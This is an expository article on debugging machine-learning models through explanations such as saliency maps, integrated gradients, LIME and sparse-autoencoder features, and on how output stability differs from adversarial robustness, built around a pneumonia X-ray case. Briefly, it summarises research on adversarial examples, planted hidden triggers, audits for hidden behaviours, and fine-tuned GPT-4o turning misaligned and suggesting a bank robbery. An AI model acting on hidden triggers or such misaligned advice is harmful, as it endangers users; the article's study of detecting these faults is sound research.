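# Debugging Machine-Learning Models Through Explanation, and How Output Stability Relates to Adversarial Robustness

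## What a model fault is, and what stability and robustness mean

A machine-learning model is a program that gets its behaviour mostly from data. Engineers write the code that trains it, but nobody writes the rule it uses to tell, for example, an infected lung from a healthy one. Training produces that rule by adjusting millions of numbers, called weights, until the outputs fit a collection of examples. The rule can therefore be wrong in ways nobody intended. Model debugging means finding and fixing these errors, and explanations, which are accounts of what a given output depended on, are among its main tools. A related field studies how far the output moves when the input changes, and whether someone can deliberately choose a change that causes a mistake.

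One study of chest X-rays is an example from both fields. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) collected 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, and a hospital network in Indiana. They trained a neural network to detect pneumonia using the NIH and Mount Sinai images. They measured its performance by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than a randomly chosen one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.931 on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai, but 0.815 on images from Indiana.

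Much of the in-house score probably came from recognizing the hospital rather than disease in the lungs. At Mount Sinai, 34.2% of X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% at NIH, so ranking patients by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861. The hospitals are easy to tell apart in the images because technicians place a metal token in the corner to mark left and right, and the tokens often differ between sites.

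### From pixels to scores

A neural network is a function. It takes an input x, here the brightness of 224 × 224 pixels, and returns a score for each possible answer. In between, the numbers pass through a stack of layers. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, write this as a chain:

a⁽⁰⁾ = x, then a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾) for each layer l, up to the output y = a⁽ᴸ⁾

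A layer's activations are the numbers a⁽ˡ⁾ it computes for a particular input. The network computes new activations for each image, but its weights, close to seven million in the pneumonia network, stay fixed once training ends.

Suppose a model gives an X-ray a score of 2.1 for "pneumonia" and 1.4 for "no pneumonia". The model answers "pneumonia", and its margin, the gap between the top score and the runner-up, is 0.7. If brightening one pixel by 0.01 raises the pneumonia score by 0.02, the score is changing twice as fast as the pixel, so the gradient of the score with respect to that pixel is about 2. The full gradient lists this rate for each number in the input. It describes only small changes, so the same rate may not hold if the pixel goes from black to white.

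Single activations are often hard to interpret, so researchers look for patterns across many of them. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that tends to stand for a recognisable concept, such as "metal object in the corner". Joshi and colleagues prefer a purely geometric definition, in which a feature is any subspace of that space (a direction is the simplest case) and any claim about its meaning needs separate evidence. This caution is sensible because calling a direction "the token feature" is a hypothesis about the network, even when it looks like a label.

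### Where a fault can sit

A model fault is a cause in the data, training, weights or use of a model that makes it give wrong or unwanted outputs. A software bug sits in a line of code, which a reviewer can find and delete. No line in the pneumonia network's code raises the score whenever a Mount Sinai token appears. Its training code followed standard practice, including stopping early so that the network would not simply memorise its examples. The trouble came from pooling data from two hospitals with very different rates of disease.

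*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) sorts model faults by where they occur. Data contamination is a defect in the training examples, such as wrong labels, or bird photos that all have a blue sky in the background, so that the model learns to associate the sky with the label "bird". Model contamination is a defect in the weights, as when a coding error resets some of them before the model makes its predictions. Test-time contamination is a defect in the inputs the model receives in use, such as images from an unfamiliar source or images preprocessed differently from the training set. The team devised these categories to test which explanation methods reveal which faults, and the results varied considerably between faults.

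The blue sky and the metal token are spurious cues, which are input patterns that went with the right answer in training but do not make the answer right. They are common in medical imaging. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) lists pen marks in photographs of skin lesions, the patient's position in Covid-19 scans, and chest drains in X-rays of collapsed lungs. The drain is a troublesome cue because doctors insert it to treat the condition. Zech and colleagues point out that a network that detects drains could miss emergency department patients who have a collapsed lung but no drain yet.

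Adebayo and colleagues concede that a fault with several causes may not fit neatly into one category. The pneumonia network is a fair example. Its unequal disease rates are a data problem, but performance suffers only on X-rays from other hospitals, which looks like a test-time problem. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, class shortcut learning, or reliance on such cues, as a failure of the model. The label is useful mainly for deciding where to intervene. An engineer could rebalance the data, change the training procedure, or reject images from hospitals that were not in the training data.

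### What an explanation can point at

Most explanations of a model's output are attributions, which are scores for how much something contributed to that output. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes attributions by what receives the score.

An explanation can trace a model's answer to part of the input. For an X-ray, the result is a heat map over the pixels, and a bright patch on the corner token would be a warning. Zhang and colleagues call this "feature attribution", using "feature" in its older sense of an input variable. An explanation can also trace the answer to a component inside the network, such as a single unit or a whole layer, and show which part of the computation carried the token's influence forward. Or it can trace the answer to training examples, listing the old X-rays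 that most influenced it. If that list were full of Mount Sinai patients with the same token but quite different lungs, it would suggest that the fault came from the pooled data.

Zhang and colleagues argue that the methods behind all of these are closely related. The methods remove or alter something and observe the output, compute gradients, or fit a simple linear model to the complicated one. The communities that developed them have mostly worked separately, which is one reason the terminology is so inconsistent.

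### How much an explanation proves

Joshi and colleagues use the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder of causation to distinguish the kinds of claims that an explanation, such as a heat map with a bright corner, might support. The lowest level is association, where A goes together with B. The next is intervention, where changing A changes B. The highest is the counterfactual, where B would have come out differently in a particular case if A had been different. Evidence for a claim at one level is not enough to support a claim at the next.

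Joshi and colleagues use the example of a language model that refuses harmful requests. If a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, can predict refusal, then that layer contains information about refusal, but it does not necessarily produce the refusal. If researchers overwrite the activations and refusals change, they have shown an effect on the prompts they tried, but there may be other mechanisms, and the effect may not survive a new way of bypassing the model's safeguards. Joshi and colleagues cite a probe that predicts well even though pushing the activations along the same direction (steering) does not reliably change behaviour. They also cite an ablation (removing a component) that suppresses a behaviour on the test set but fails on different data.

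The X-ray study follows the same steps, starting with association. Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital from the image, and it was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images. Its heat maps highlighted the metal token. These results show that the hospital can be identified from the images, but they don't establish whether the pneumonia network uses that information.

So the team assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, keeping pneumonia at 5% overall and varying only how the cases were split between the two sites. With 5% at each, the network scored 0.739 in-house and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, the in-house score rose to 0.899 and the Indiana score fell to 0.641. This is good evidence that unequal disease rates lead a network to use the hospital as a cue, but not that the token in particular was responsible.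 On average, 36 of the 49 regions into which the team divided each NIH image were enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty, so covering the corner would probably have left most of the fault in place.

Someone who has to ship a working model most needs a repair that holds on new cases, a practical rung that Pearl's ladder lacks. Explanations alone do not supply one. Adebayo (2022), in *Towards Effective Tools for Debugging Machine Learning Models*, concluded that the methods then current offered no direct route to a fix. Janizek and Erion (2020), in *An Adversarial Approach for the Robust Classification of Pneumonia from Chest Radiographs*, did achieve such a repair for a different cue, the direction from which the X-ray was taken. They trained a pneumonia classifier to be invariant to that direction, and it outperformed a standard model at outside hospitals. Even this result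 does not confirm the diagnosis behind the repair, because retraining alters a great many weights at once and a repair can succeed for other reasons.

### Four properties that people confuse

Accuracy is the most familiar measure of a model's performance. *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), adopts a standard definition of accuracy as the closeness of results to the true values. For a classifier, this usually means the share of correct answers on a test set, or a summary such as the AUC. The result depends heavily on where the test set came from, and *A retrospective study of deep learning generalization across two centers* observes that developers often draw it from the same source as the training data. This can be badly misleading. In *Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021), one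 classifier scored a perfect 1.00 on sources it had trained on but 0.38 on others, which is worse than random guessing.

Output stability concerns changes that should not matter, such as a slightly darker exposure or a patient standing a centimetre to the left. Average-case stability is how little the output moves under a typical such change. Measuring it takes little computation, because it only requires averaging over a few hundred or a few thousand sampled changes. But a stable model can still be wrong. A network that relies on the metal token could easily pass such a test, since the token is just as visible in a darker picture.

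Adversarial robustness replaces the typical change with the worst one. An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered on purpose, usually slightly, so that the model errs, and a robust model stays correct under the worst alteration the attacker is allowed to make. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, give a common way to measure it:

the average, over inputs x with true answers y, of max L(f(x′), y), where x′ ranges over all inputs with D(x, x′) < ε

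L is the loss, a number that grows as the answer gets worse; D measures how different two inputs are; and ε limits how much the attacker may change the input. The "max" makes this hard, because random sampling can't be relied on to find a maximum. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails once in a billion tries. A million random tests would have just under a 0.1% chance of revealing a failure, but an adversary who searches for one may find it quickly.

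The formula has a definite meaning only once D and ε are fixed. A threat model fixes them as part of stating what the attacker wants, what the attacker knows, and which changes the attacker may make. The attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker has the whole model, to black-box, where the attacker can at most send inputs and see the outputs. For the pneumonia network, one threat model might allow a tiny change to every pixel, while another might allow the attacker only to place a Mount Sinai token on an NIH patient. A network could withstand the pixel changes and fail completely against the token, so *Physical AI* (2026) warns against comparing attack success rates across threat models.

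Reliability is the broadest of the four. Pan and colleagues define it as dependable performance of the intended function over a stated period and under stated operating conditions, backed by evidence. A reliability claim for the pneumonia network would have to name the hospitals, the equipment and the dates. Even a claim limited to Mount Sinai would not be safe, because the network's scores might shift if the hospital moved scanners between departments, even if the patients stayed the same. The inpatient wards and the emergency department there used scanners from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished the two departments in all 6,254 test images. Pneumonia was also more common on the wards, at 41.1% compared with 32.8% in the emergency department.

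Researchers do not agree on whether attacks belong under this heading. Pan and colleagues include them among the operating conditions that a claim must specify. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, leave attacks out and study only natural variation and accidental faults. Even with attacks excluded, they found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. The word "robustness" also has several meanings. Rabanser and colleagues use it for tolerance of ordinary disturbances, NIST for maintaining performance in a wide variety of circumstances, and Carlini and colleagues for performance in the worst case. Readers learn very little from the claim that a model is "robust" unless they know which meaning the writer intended.

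### Where explanation and attack meet

Explaining an output means finding what it depends on. An attacker looks for something it wrongly depends on and changes that. The two often use the same mathematics. Plotting the gradient of a score over the pixels is one of the oldest ways to explain an image classifier, and NIST (2025) describes white-box attackers who compute gradients to find the alteration that flips the answer. An engineer can use a heat map to see that the network relies on the metal token in the corner of the image, and a fraudster can use the same map to learn what to place on the patient. The engineer's task is harder, because the engineer has to find every such dependence and the fraudster needs only one. What helps an attacker may also help the engineer less, because some of the alterations NIST describes are too small for a person to notice. An explanation that points to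 one of those may give the engineer nothing as easy to name or remove as a metal token.

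## Explaining a prediction by its inputs

An engineer makes a heat map over an X-ray by scoring how much each pixel contributed to the model's answer. The many methods for computing these scores often disagree. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2023) applied three popular methods to a network that looks for security holes in computer code. One method counted the function name "wcscpy" in favour of the network's answer, another counted it against, and the third gave it almost no weight. The methods measure slightly different things, so a heat map is hard to interpret without knowing which method produced its scores.

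### Gradients and saturation

The plain gradient is the simplest score, and a saliency map shows its size at each pixel as brightness. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to an input, which can differ from how much that input contributes. Suppose a linear model computes 3*a* + 0.5*b*, with *a* = 0.1 and *b* = 4. The gradient is 3 for *a* and 0.5 for *b*, so *a* looks six times as important. But *a* supplies only 0.3 of the total of 2.3, and *b* supplies the other 2. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions.

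In a deep network both scores can fail. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give an example with a single input:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. So f rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, and stays at 1 for all larger x. At x = 2 the function has saturated, so its gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 0 × 2 = 0. Both methods therefore attribute nothing to the only input, even though changing it from 2 to 0 would reduce the output from 1 to 0.

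Integrated gradients, the remedy that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, starts from a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of evidence. For images they suggest an all-black picture. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real input, averages the gradients along the way, and multiplies by the distance each input has moved:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

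F is the model's score, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, so the path is x = 2α. The gradient is 1 until x reaches 1, halfway along the path, and 0 after that, so the integral is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. A computer can approximate the integral by averaging gradients sampled along the path. At x = 0.25, 0.75, 1.25 and 1.75, the gradients are 1, 1, 0 and 0, which again average 0.5. Real networks need between 20 and 300 gradient calculations.

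The attribution of 1 equals the full change in the output, from f(0) = 0 to f(2) = 1. Integrated gradients always have this property, known as completeness, for any function that is differentiable almost everywhere:

Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = F(x) − F(x′)

Completeness fixes the total credit but not how to divide it among the inputs. For the function min(x₁, x₂), with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients give all the credit to x₁ because it is the smaller number all along the path. A method from economics, which averages over every order in which the inputs could change, gives each input half. Both methods satisfy completeness, and Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring one answer is somewhat subjective. They relied on axioms such as completeness because they could not find a convincing experimental test. An odd-looking map may reflect a fault in either the model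 or the method.

The credit each pixel gets also depends on the baseline. With a black baseline, xᵢ − x′ᵢ is zero for every black pixel, so those pixels get no credit however much the network relies on them. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a research programme on networks with planted hidden triggers, lists this dependence as a limitation of using integrated gradients to detect such networks.

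### Fitting a simple model around one prediction

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs no gradients and works on any classifier. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, start from the idea that a complicated model may behave simply near one input. They fit a simple model there, called a local surrogate, and use its weights as the explanation.

For a photograph, LIME first divides the image into patches of similar neighbouring pixels. It then makes many copies with random patches greyed out and records the classifier's score for each copy. Finally it fits a linear model g that predicts the score from the patches that remain, by minimising

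Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f(z) is the classifier's score for the altered copy z, and z′ is a list of ones and zeros that records which patches were left visible. The weight π(z) shrinks as the copy gets further from the original, so nearby copies count most. LIME also caps the number of patches that g may use, because an explanation with hundreds of parts is too hard to take in. If a patch has a weight of 0.3 in g, leaving it visible adds roughly 0.3 to the score.

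Describing an image by its patches limits what LIME can express. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photos "retro". The tint covers the whole photo, so no set of patches explains the label. And if the classifier is highly non-linear even close to the input, there may be no faithful linear explanation.

### Early successes

The case for these maps rests largely on a few memorable discoveries. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it correctly labeled 94% of held-out posts. LIME showed that one of its predictions depended on the words "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. Measuring accuracy did not reveal this problem, which is a common failure. *Reproducibility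 study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that test sets often contain the same spurious cues as the training data.

Ribeiro and colleagues' best-known example is a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. LIME highlighted the snow, but they had deliberately built a bad classifier and already knew what it relied on. The example shows that an explanation can display a known fault, but it is rather weak evidence that one would help anyone find an unknown fault.

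The "Clever Hans" classifier is a better argument because nobody had planted its fault. It is named after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was responding to cues from the people watching. In 2019 Sebastian Lapuschkin and others examined a model that classified pictures of horses and cars. They used layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the output score back through the network and divides it among the units at each layer. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) recount in *Feature salience* that the resulting maps highlighted a photographer's watermark, which was more common in one class than the other.

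Lapuschkin's team also tried to avoid inspecting maps one at a time. Their SpRAy technique clusters the maps of many images, so that a strategy the model uses repeatedly shows up as a group. However, *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) reports that SpRAy did not reliably identify spurious patterns, especially when they occurred together with the real features of the class. Models learn most spurious cues through such co-occurrence. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) reports that most map-based work on these cues still examines images one by one, with no statistical test across the dataset.

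### Testing the maps on planted faults

A fairer test is to plant a fault and see whether the maps reveal it. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues tested 15 attribution methods this way, using faults from each of their categories.

To create a spurious cue, they pasted every bird in a training set onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The resulting network classified empty backgrounds with 97% accuracy, so it had clearly learned the scenery. They then compared its explanation maps with an ideal map that gave all the credit to the background, using the structural similarity index, which is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. Thirteen of the 15 methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and the other two scored below 0.08. Against a less strict ideal map, weighted by the map of a background with no animal in it, all 15 scored at least 0.78. The maps did show the fault,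 at least to someone who knew to check the background.

However, the maps would give an engineer almost no help in finding mislabelled examples. The team flipped 10% of the training labels and compared maps of the same image from two networks, one trained with the image's correct label and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method.

The most damaging result came from a test that replaced an image classifier's learned weights with random ones, starting at the top layer and working down. Adebayo and others had introduced this kind of "sanity check" for saliency maps in 2018. The top layers turn the features the network has detected into a choice of answer, so a map that explains the choice should change when their weights are randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation and several related methods, including one version of LRP, hardly changed. These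 methods alter the gradient calculation on its way back through the network, often in ways that give cleaner maps, but a clean map is of little use if it looks nearly the same after the weights are randomized.

The team also looked at inputs from outside the training data. For a clothing image, maps from a clothing classifier sometimes looked much like maps from a network trained on ordinary photographs, although the two networks ranked the pixels in essentially unrelated ways. This alone makes it risky to judge maps by eye.

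Then 54 people acted as quality testers for a company selling a dog-breed classifier. They saw photos, predictions and maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend the model for sale. The median ratings for the three kinds of map were 4, 4 and 3 with a sound model, and 2, 2 and 3 with a model that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the maps highlighted something unexpected, but some recommended the model anyway. Participants firmly rejected the models with other faults, mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Adebayo and colleagues caution that this may be peculiar to dogs. People who can't judge the answer themselves, as with many medical images, might pay more attention to the map.

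### Cues that nobody suspects

In all these tests the researchers knew what they were looking for, which an engineer about to ship a model usually doesn't. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied the engineer's situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using X-rays of hands and knees and photos of dogs. They added a hospital tag to the hand X-ray of every child who had not reached puberty, so that a network estimating bone age could use the tag instead of the bones. Other versions used a striped pattern or a blurred background.

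They measured a model's reliance on a cue directly by adding the cue to images that lacked it and that the model had not assigned to the favoured class, then counting how often the model switched to that class. A model counted as faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as sound if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

When the tag was in the image, the maps of both the faulty and the sound models highlighted it. For the hand X-rays, the plain gradient map of a faulty model had a similarity of 0.65 with an ideal map of the tag, compared with 0.56 for a sound model. For the dog photos, the order was reversed, with 0.71 for the faulty model and 0.76 for the sound one. In either case, an engineer who saw the tag highlighted could not have told which model was faulty. Every attribution method failed on blur, even when the researchers knew to look for it.

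They also compared maps of ordinary images, with no tag in them, from faulty and sound models. The paper concludes that these maps do not reveal an unknown cue, although the two models' maps did differ. For three of the four methods, the similarity on hand X-rays was between 0.35 and 0.39, which is weak by the team's own rule of thumb. But an engineer who has only the faulty model can't make this comparison, and no map can highlight a tag that isn't in the image. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes the same problem with a model that had learned to rely on an artificial patch. A heat map of a misclassified test image gave no sign of the patch because only the training images contained it, so finding it required looking at the training data.

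The 2022 team also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before. Participants who didn't know about the possible cues gave a faulty model a median rating of 4 out of 5 with no explanation and 3 with a saliency map, which is an improvement but not a clear rejection. Among those who knew about the cues, only a concept test led to rejection, with a median rating of 2. In a concept test, the user names a concept, such as "hospital tag", and measures how much the prediction depends on it.

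### Does the map show the model or the picture?

The false alarms suggest that maps may partly reflect what stands out in an image. Clark and colleagues tested this in 2026 with 4,800 photos of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In one training set they put a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats. In another they put it on half of each, so that it didn't help tell them apart, and in a third they left it out. Networks trained on the first set clearly used the watermark, since their AUC was 0.92 on images with the same pattern but 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on both animals.

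With all five methods tested, the watermarked area got about twice the average importance whenever the test image had a watermark, whichever network produced the map. If maps show what a model has learned, the watermark should have been much brighter for networks trained with an informative watermark than for the others. The presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in importance, compared with at most 3% for whether it had been informative or useless in training. Maps from networks trained without watermarks highlighted it more strongly than the rest. The maps looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which involves no trained model.

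In a further test, the team reversed the colour coding so that dark pixels had high values and bright pixels had low ones. The pictures stayed the same and the networks performed about as well as before, but some methods now gave the watermark less importance than the same area of the image without it. This is roughly what one would expect from scores that multiply a gradient by the pixel's value.

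The team used absolute scores, which discard the difference between evidence for "dog" and evidence for "cat", and maps that keep the sign might separate the networks better. A network trained on useless watermarks may also have to detect them in order to ignore them, so some of the importance assigned to them could be genuine. Still, the LRP settings included the ones from the Clever Hans study, so the watermark in that study would probably have shown up on the map whether or not the model was using it. It was suspicious because the researchers then checked and found that it was associated with one class.

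Measuring whether a map is faithful to its model is also difficult. A common test deletes the parts of the input ranked highest by the map and measures how far the model's score falls. He and colleagues tried this on one piece of code. Deleting the 20% ranked highest by the plain gradient lowered the score by 72.33%, and deleting the 20% ranked highest by integrated gradients lowered it by 72.39%. Deleting a random 20% lowered it more, by 88.13%. Deletion produces inputs unlike anything in the training data, so the score may fall for reasons unrelated to the map.

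He and colleagues prefer to train a hidden trigger into a model gradually and check whether the map covers more of the trigger as the model responds more strongly to it. In one example, the correlation was 0.979 for the plain gradient and 0.607 for LIME. They also found that methods that did well on such tests were better at exposing spurious cues. This seems to conflict with Clark and colleagues, but a correlation can be high even when the changes are small, so a map may follow what a model learns while most of its brightness comes from the input image.

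### People looking for faults

Machine-learning practitioners can use explanations to find faults in a model when they have several kinds of explanation and time to explore. In *How can Explainability Methods be Used to Support Bug Identification*, Balayn, Rikalo and colleagues (2022) gave a bird classifier with planted faults to 18 practitioners with varying experience in computer vision. One species, the gila woodpecker, always appeared with a cactus in the training images, so the model had learned to look for cacti. The participants had heat maps, lists of the concepts the model used most, and a tool for querying them. Two-thirds succeeded in identifying faults, and the average was 3.5 faults with suitable corrections. Participants who had worked with computer vision generally found more. Some of those without that experience found one fault or none and did not know where to start.

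Participants tended to miss faults behind the model's correct answers, because they began with its mistakes and often forgot that a correct answer can have a bad reason behind it. For example, the model recognised hooded mergansers, a kind of duck, by the water around them, which worked on the test images. Participants mostly found such faults by accident, through the list of concepts, or after a nudge from the researchers. Some also formed a theory from very few images and did not check it. Everyone in the study had the explanations, so the study can't show how many faults participants would have found without them.

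Other experiments show how easily the benefit disappears. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a study in which people learned to predict a classifier's answers on tasks that included the wolf and husky one. Some of them received maps of whatever was visually prominent in the image, with no connection to the classifier, and they did worse than people who had no maps. That is worrying if ordinary attribution maps largely show visual prominence, as Clark and colleagues found. People may also not look closely at explanations. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants did not read every explanation in detail, as the researchers had assumed they would.

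In *From Attribution to Action*, Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026) watched eight researchers and engineers debug CLIP, a model that matches images with text. At first the participants saw only attributions to the model's internal features. Later they could also turn those features down and see how the model responded. Seven of the eight worked out that writing in the image was misleading the model, and all eight spotted a gender bias in how it classified jobs. Once they could intervene, all of them began testing their theories, and six based their trust mainly on the model's response. The intervention always came second, so some of the change may reflect practice. The study had only eight participants and no comparison group, so its evidence is suggestive at best.

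*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) notes that evaluations with domain experts doing their real tasks remain rare, although they are often the most relevant evidence for a decision.

### Automated auditors

Language models can now do some of this investigation themselves, and the successful ones mostly run experiments. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that proposes a cue, tests it by generating or editing images rather than reading heat maps, and revises its theory when the scores don't fit. On 130 vision models with planted dependencies, it did better than versions that could not revise their conclusions. It also found unreported dependencies in existing models. CLIP recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and a detector trained for self-driving cars relied on crosswalks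 to find pedestrians.

The same approach works on text. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline that looks for odd behaviour in language models and edits the prompt to find the cause. Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the pipeline renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in 1 of 30. Like a saliency map, this explains an output by its input, and the edit also tests whether that input caused the output.

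Karvonen and colleagues also checked whether explanations help an automated predictor foresee the effect of such edits. The predictor did no better with three tools that read a model's internal activations than it did by reading the conversation alone. In Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues' *AuditBench* (2026), an automated investigator looked for hidden behaviours in 56 language models. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary chat and 58.0% with a tool that generated many varied prompts. Tools that looked inside the models helped with some of them but did worse than the best prompting tools. These studies show that an explanation can contain relevant information without helping an investigator, much as happened with the human testers. Neither study included an input-attribution map, so they don't show that maps would fail.

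### What a map can confirm

A map is most useful for checking an existing suspicion. According to the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, the cue must be visible, the image must contain it, and the attribution must be for the class that the cue favours. For the pneumonia network, an engineer would map the pneumonia score on X-rays that contain the Mount Sinai token. A bright token would fit the suspicion, but a metal token on a dark background might be bright on any network's map. So the engineer needs a comparison, such as a map of the same image from a network trained with equal disease rates at both hospitals, or one from the original network with the token covered.

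Even if the token were dim in the attribution map, the network could still be using the hospital's identity to make its prediction. The gradient at the token may have saturated, or the token's brightness may be close to the baseline. The network could also be identifying the hospital from another part of the image, which Zech and colleagues found was possible from most regions.

Using the map to raise a new suspicion is harder, because someone has to realise that the bright area shouldn't matter. A blurred background isn't confined to one spot on the map. A chest drain is easier to locate, but it would look like a sensible feature for a model that detects collapsed lungs to use, and only someone who knew it was a treatment would see the problem.

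Some newer methods use the investigator's question as an input. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) deals with AI agents, whose actions may depend on something that happened many steps earlier. The auditor has to think of a question about one aspect of an action and ask it in plain language, and the method then ranks the earlier steps by their relevance to that question. It accurately recovered the sources and the intermediate evidence on the benchmark built for it, and also worked on two others without further training.

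## Finding the internal features behind a wrong answer

An input attribution can show an engineer which word or pixel an answer depended on, but not what the network did with it. The fault may lie anywhere between the input and the answer. To find it, the engineer has to examine the activations and work out which ones the wrong answer depends on.

### Ablation and probes

The most direct test is ablation, which means removing a component, running the model again and seeing whether the answer changes. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, tried this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. They gave it 300 sentences in which, for example, John and Mary go to a store and John gives a drink to someone, so the right continuation is "Mary". The model got 79.7% of the sentences right, but it failed on 42 of the 45 sentences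 where the object was "the keys", compared with 19 of the other 255.

The two researchers looked for the cause with a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned list. For an activation vector a, the SAE computes a strength fᵢ for every feature i, nearly all of them zero, so that

a ≈ b + Σᵢ fᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the direction of feature i and b is a fixed offset. Training an SAE rewards an accurate approximation and penalises the use of many features at once. The GPT-2 layer has 768 activations at each word, and its SAE has 24,576 features. The features have no names until a person or a language model reads the texts on which each one is strongest and names it.

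One feature had an average strength of 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes, but it seems to have detected only the word "keys". A language model had labelled it as concerning cryptographic keys. The label and the difference in strength suggest that GPT-2 processes house keys as encryption keys and fails to track the people. But when Moghadasi and Ghaderi subtracted the feature's contribution fᵢdᵢ from the activations, accuracy on the "keys" sentences fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three right answers to two. The feature was also active in three successes, which were almost certainly the three "keys" sentences that GPT-2 got right.

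The failed ablation rules out only the simplest explanation, that one feature alone caused the error. Several features may have carried the same information, so that removing one made no difference, or the error may have arisen in an earlier layer. The scoring also counted any word other than the expected name as a failure, so GPT-2 may not have confused the two people. When the pair generated new sentences with four other random seeds, GPT-2 still had trouble with keys, but a different feature ranked highest each time.

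They also trained a probe to predict from the activations whether the model would fail. The probe reached an AUC of 0.929 on the raw activations and 0.927 on the 100 SAE features that differed most between failures and successes, so the SAE made the signal easier to read without adding to it. Engineers can train probes at successive layers to see where a piece of information first becomes readable, which narrows the search. Here, though, the probe probably detected little more than the word "keys", which an engineer could have found by sorting the failures by object.

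### Too many features to test

Ablation requires a separate run of the model for each feature. The SAEs that OpenAI uses typically have about two million features. If a run took a tenth of a second, testing them all would take more than two days for each answer, so some way of choosing which features to test is essential.

One way to choose which features to examine is to compare two models. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) did this in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, which studies how further training on bad advice in one narrow area can make a model behave badly in many others. After training on wrong advice about car maintenance, for example, GPT-4o suggested that a user who needed money quickly rob a bank. The team measured the average strength of 2.1 million SAE features on 44 prompts, before and after the harmful training, and kept the 1,000 that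 had risen most. They then steered the original model with each one, adding a multiple of dᵢ to its activations, and kept the ten that most strongly controlled the bad behaviour. Adding one of these, which they named "toxic persona", made the original model misbehave, and subtracting it reduced misbehaviour in the retrained models.

This procedure needs a sound model to compare with the faulty one, and often none exists. It could also discard the real cause at the first step, because the features that changed most may not be the ones that cause the fault. In *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, two members of the team, Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), proposed an alternative that needs only the faulty model. They estimate the effect of ablating each feature without carrying out the ablations.

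### Estimating an ablation

For one prompt and the completion the model wrote in reply, let L be the completion's log-loss, the negative logarithm of its probability, which rises as the completion becomes less likely. Let a be the activation vector in a middle layer at one word of the prompt, and let ā be the average activation over a large and varied set of prompts. Feature i has a direction dᵢ of length 1. The gradient g lists how fast L changes with each number in a.

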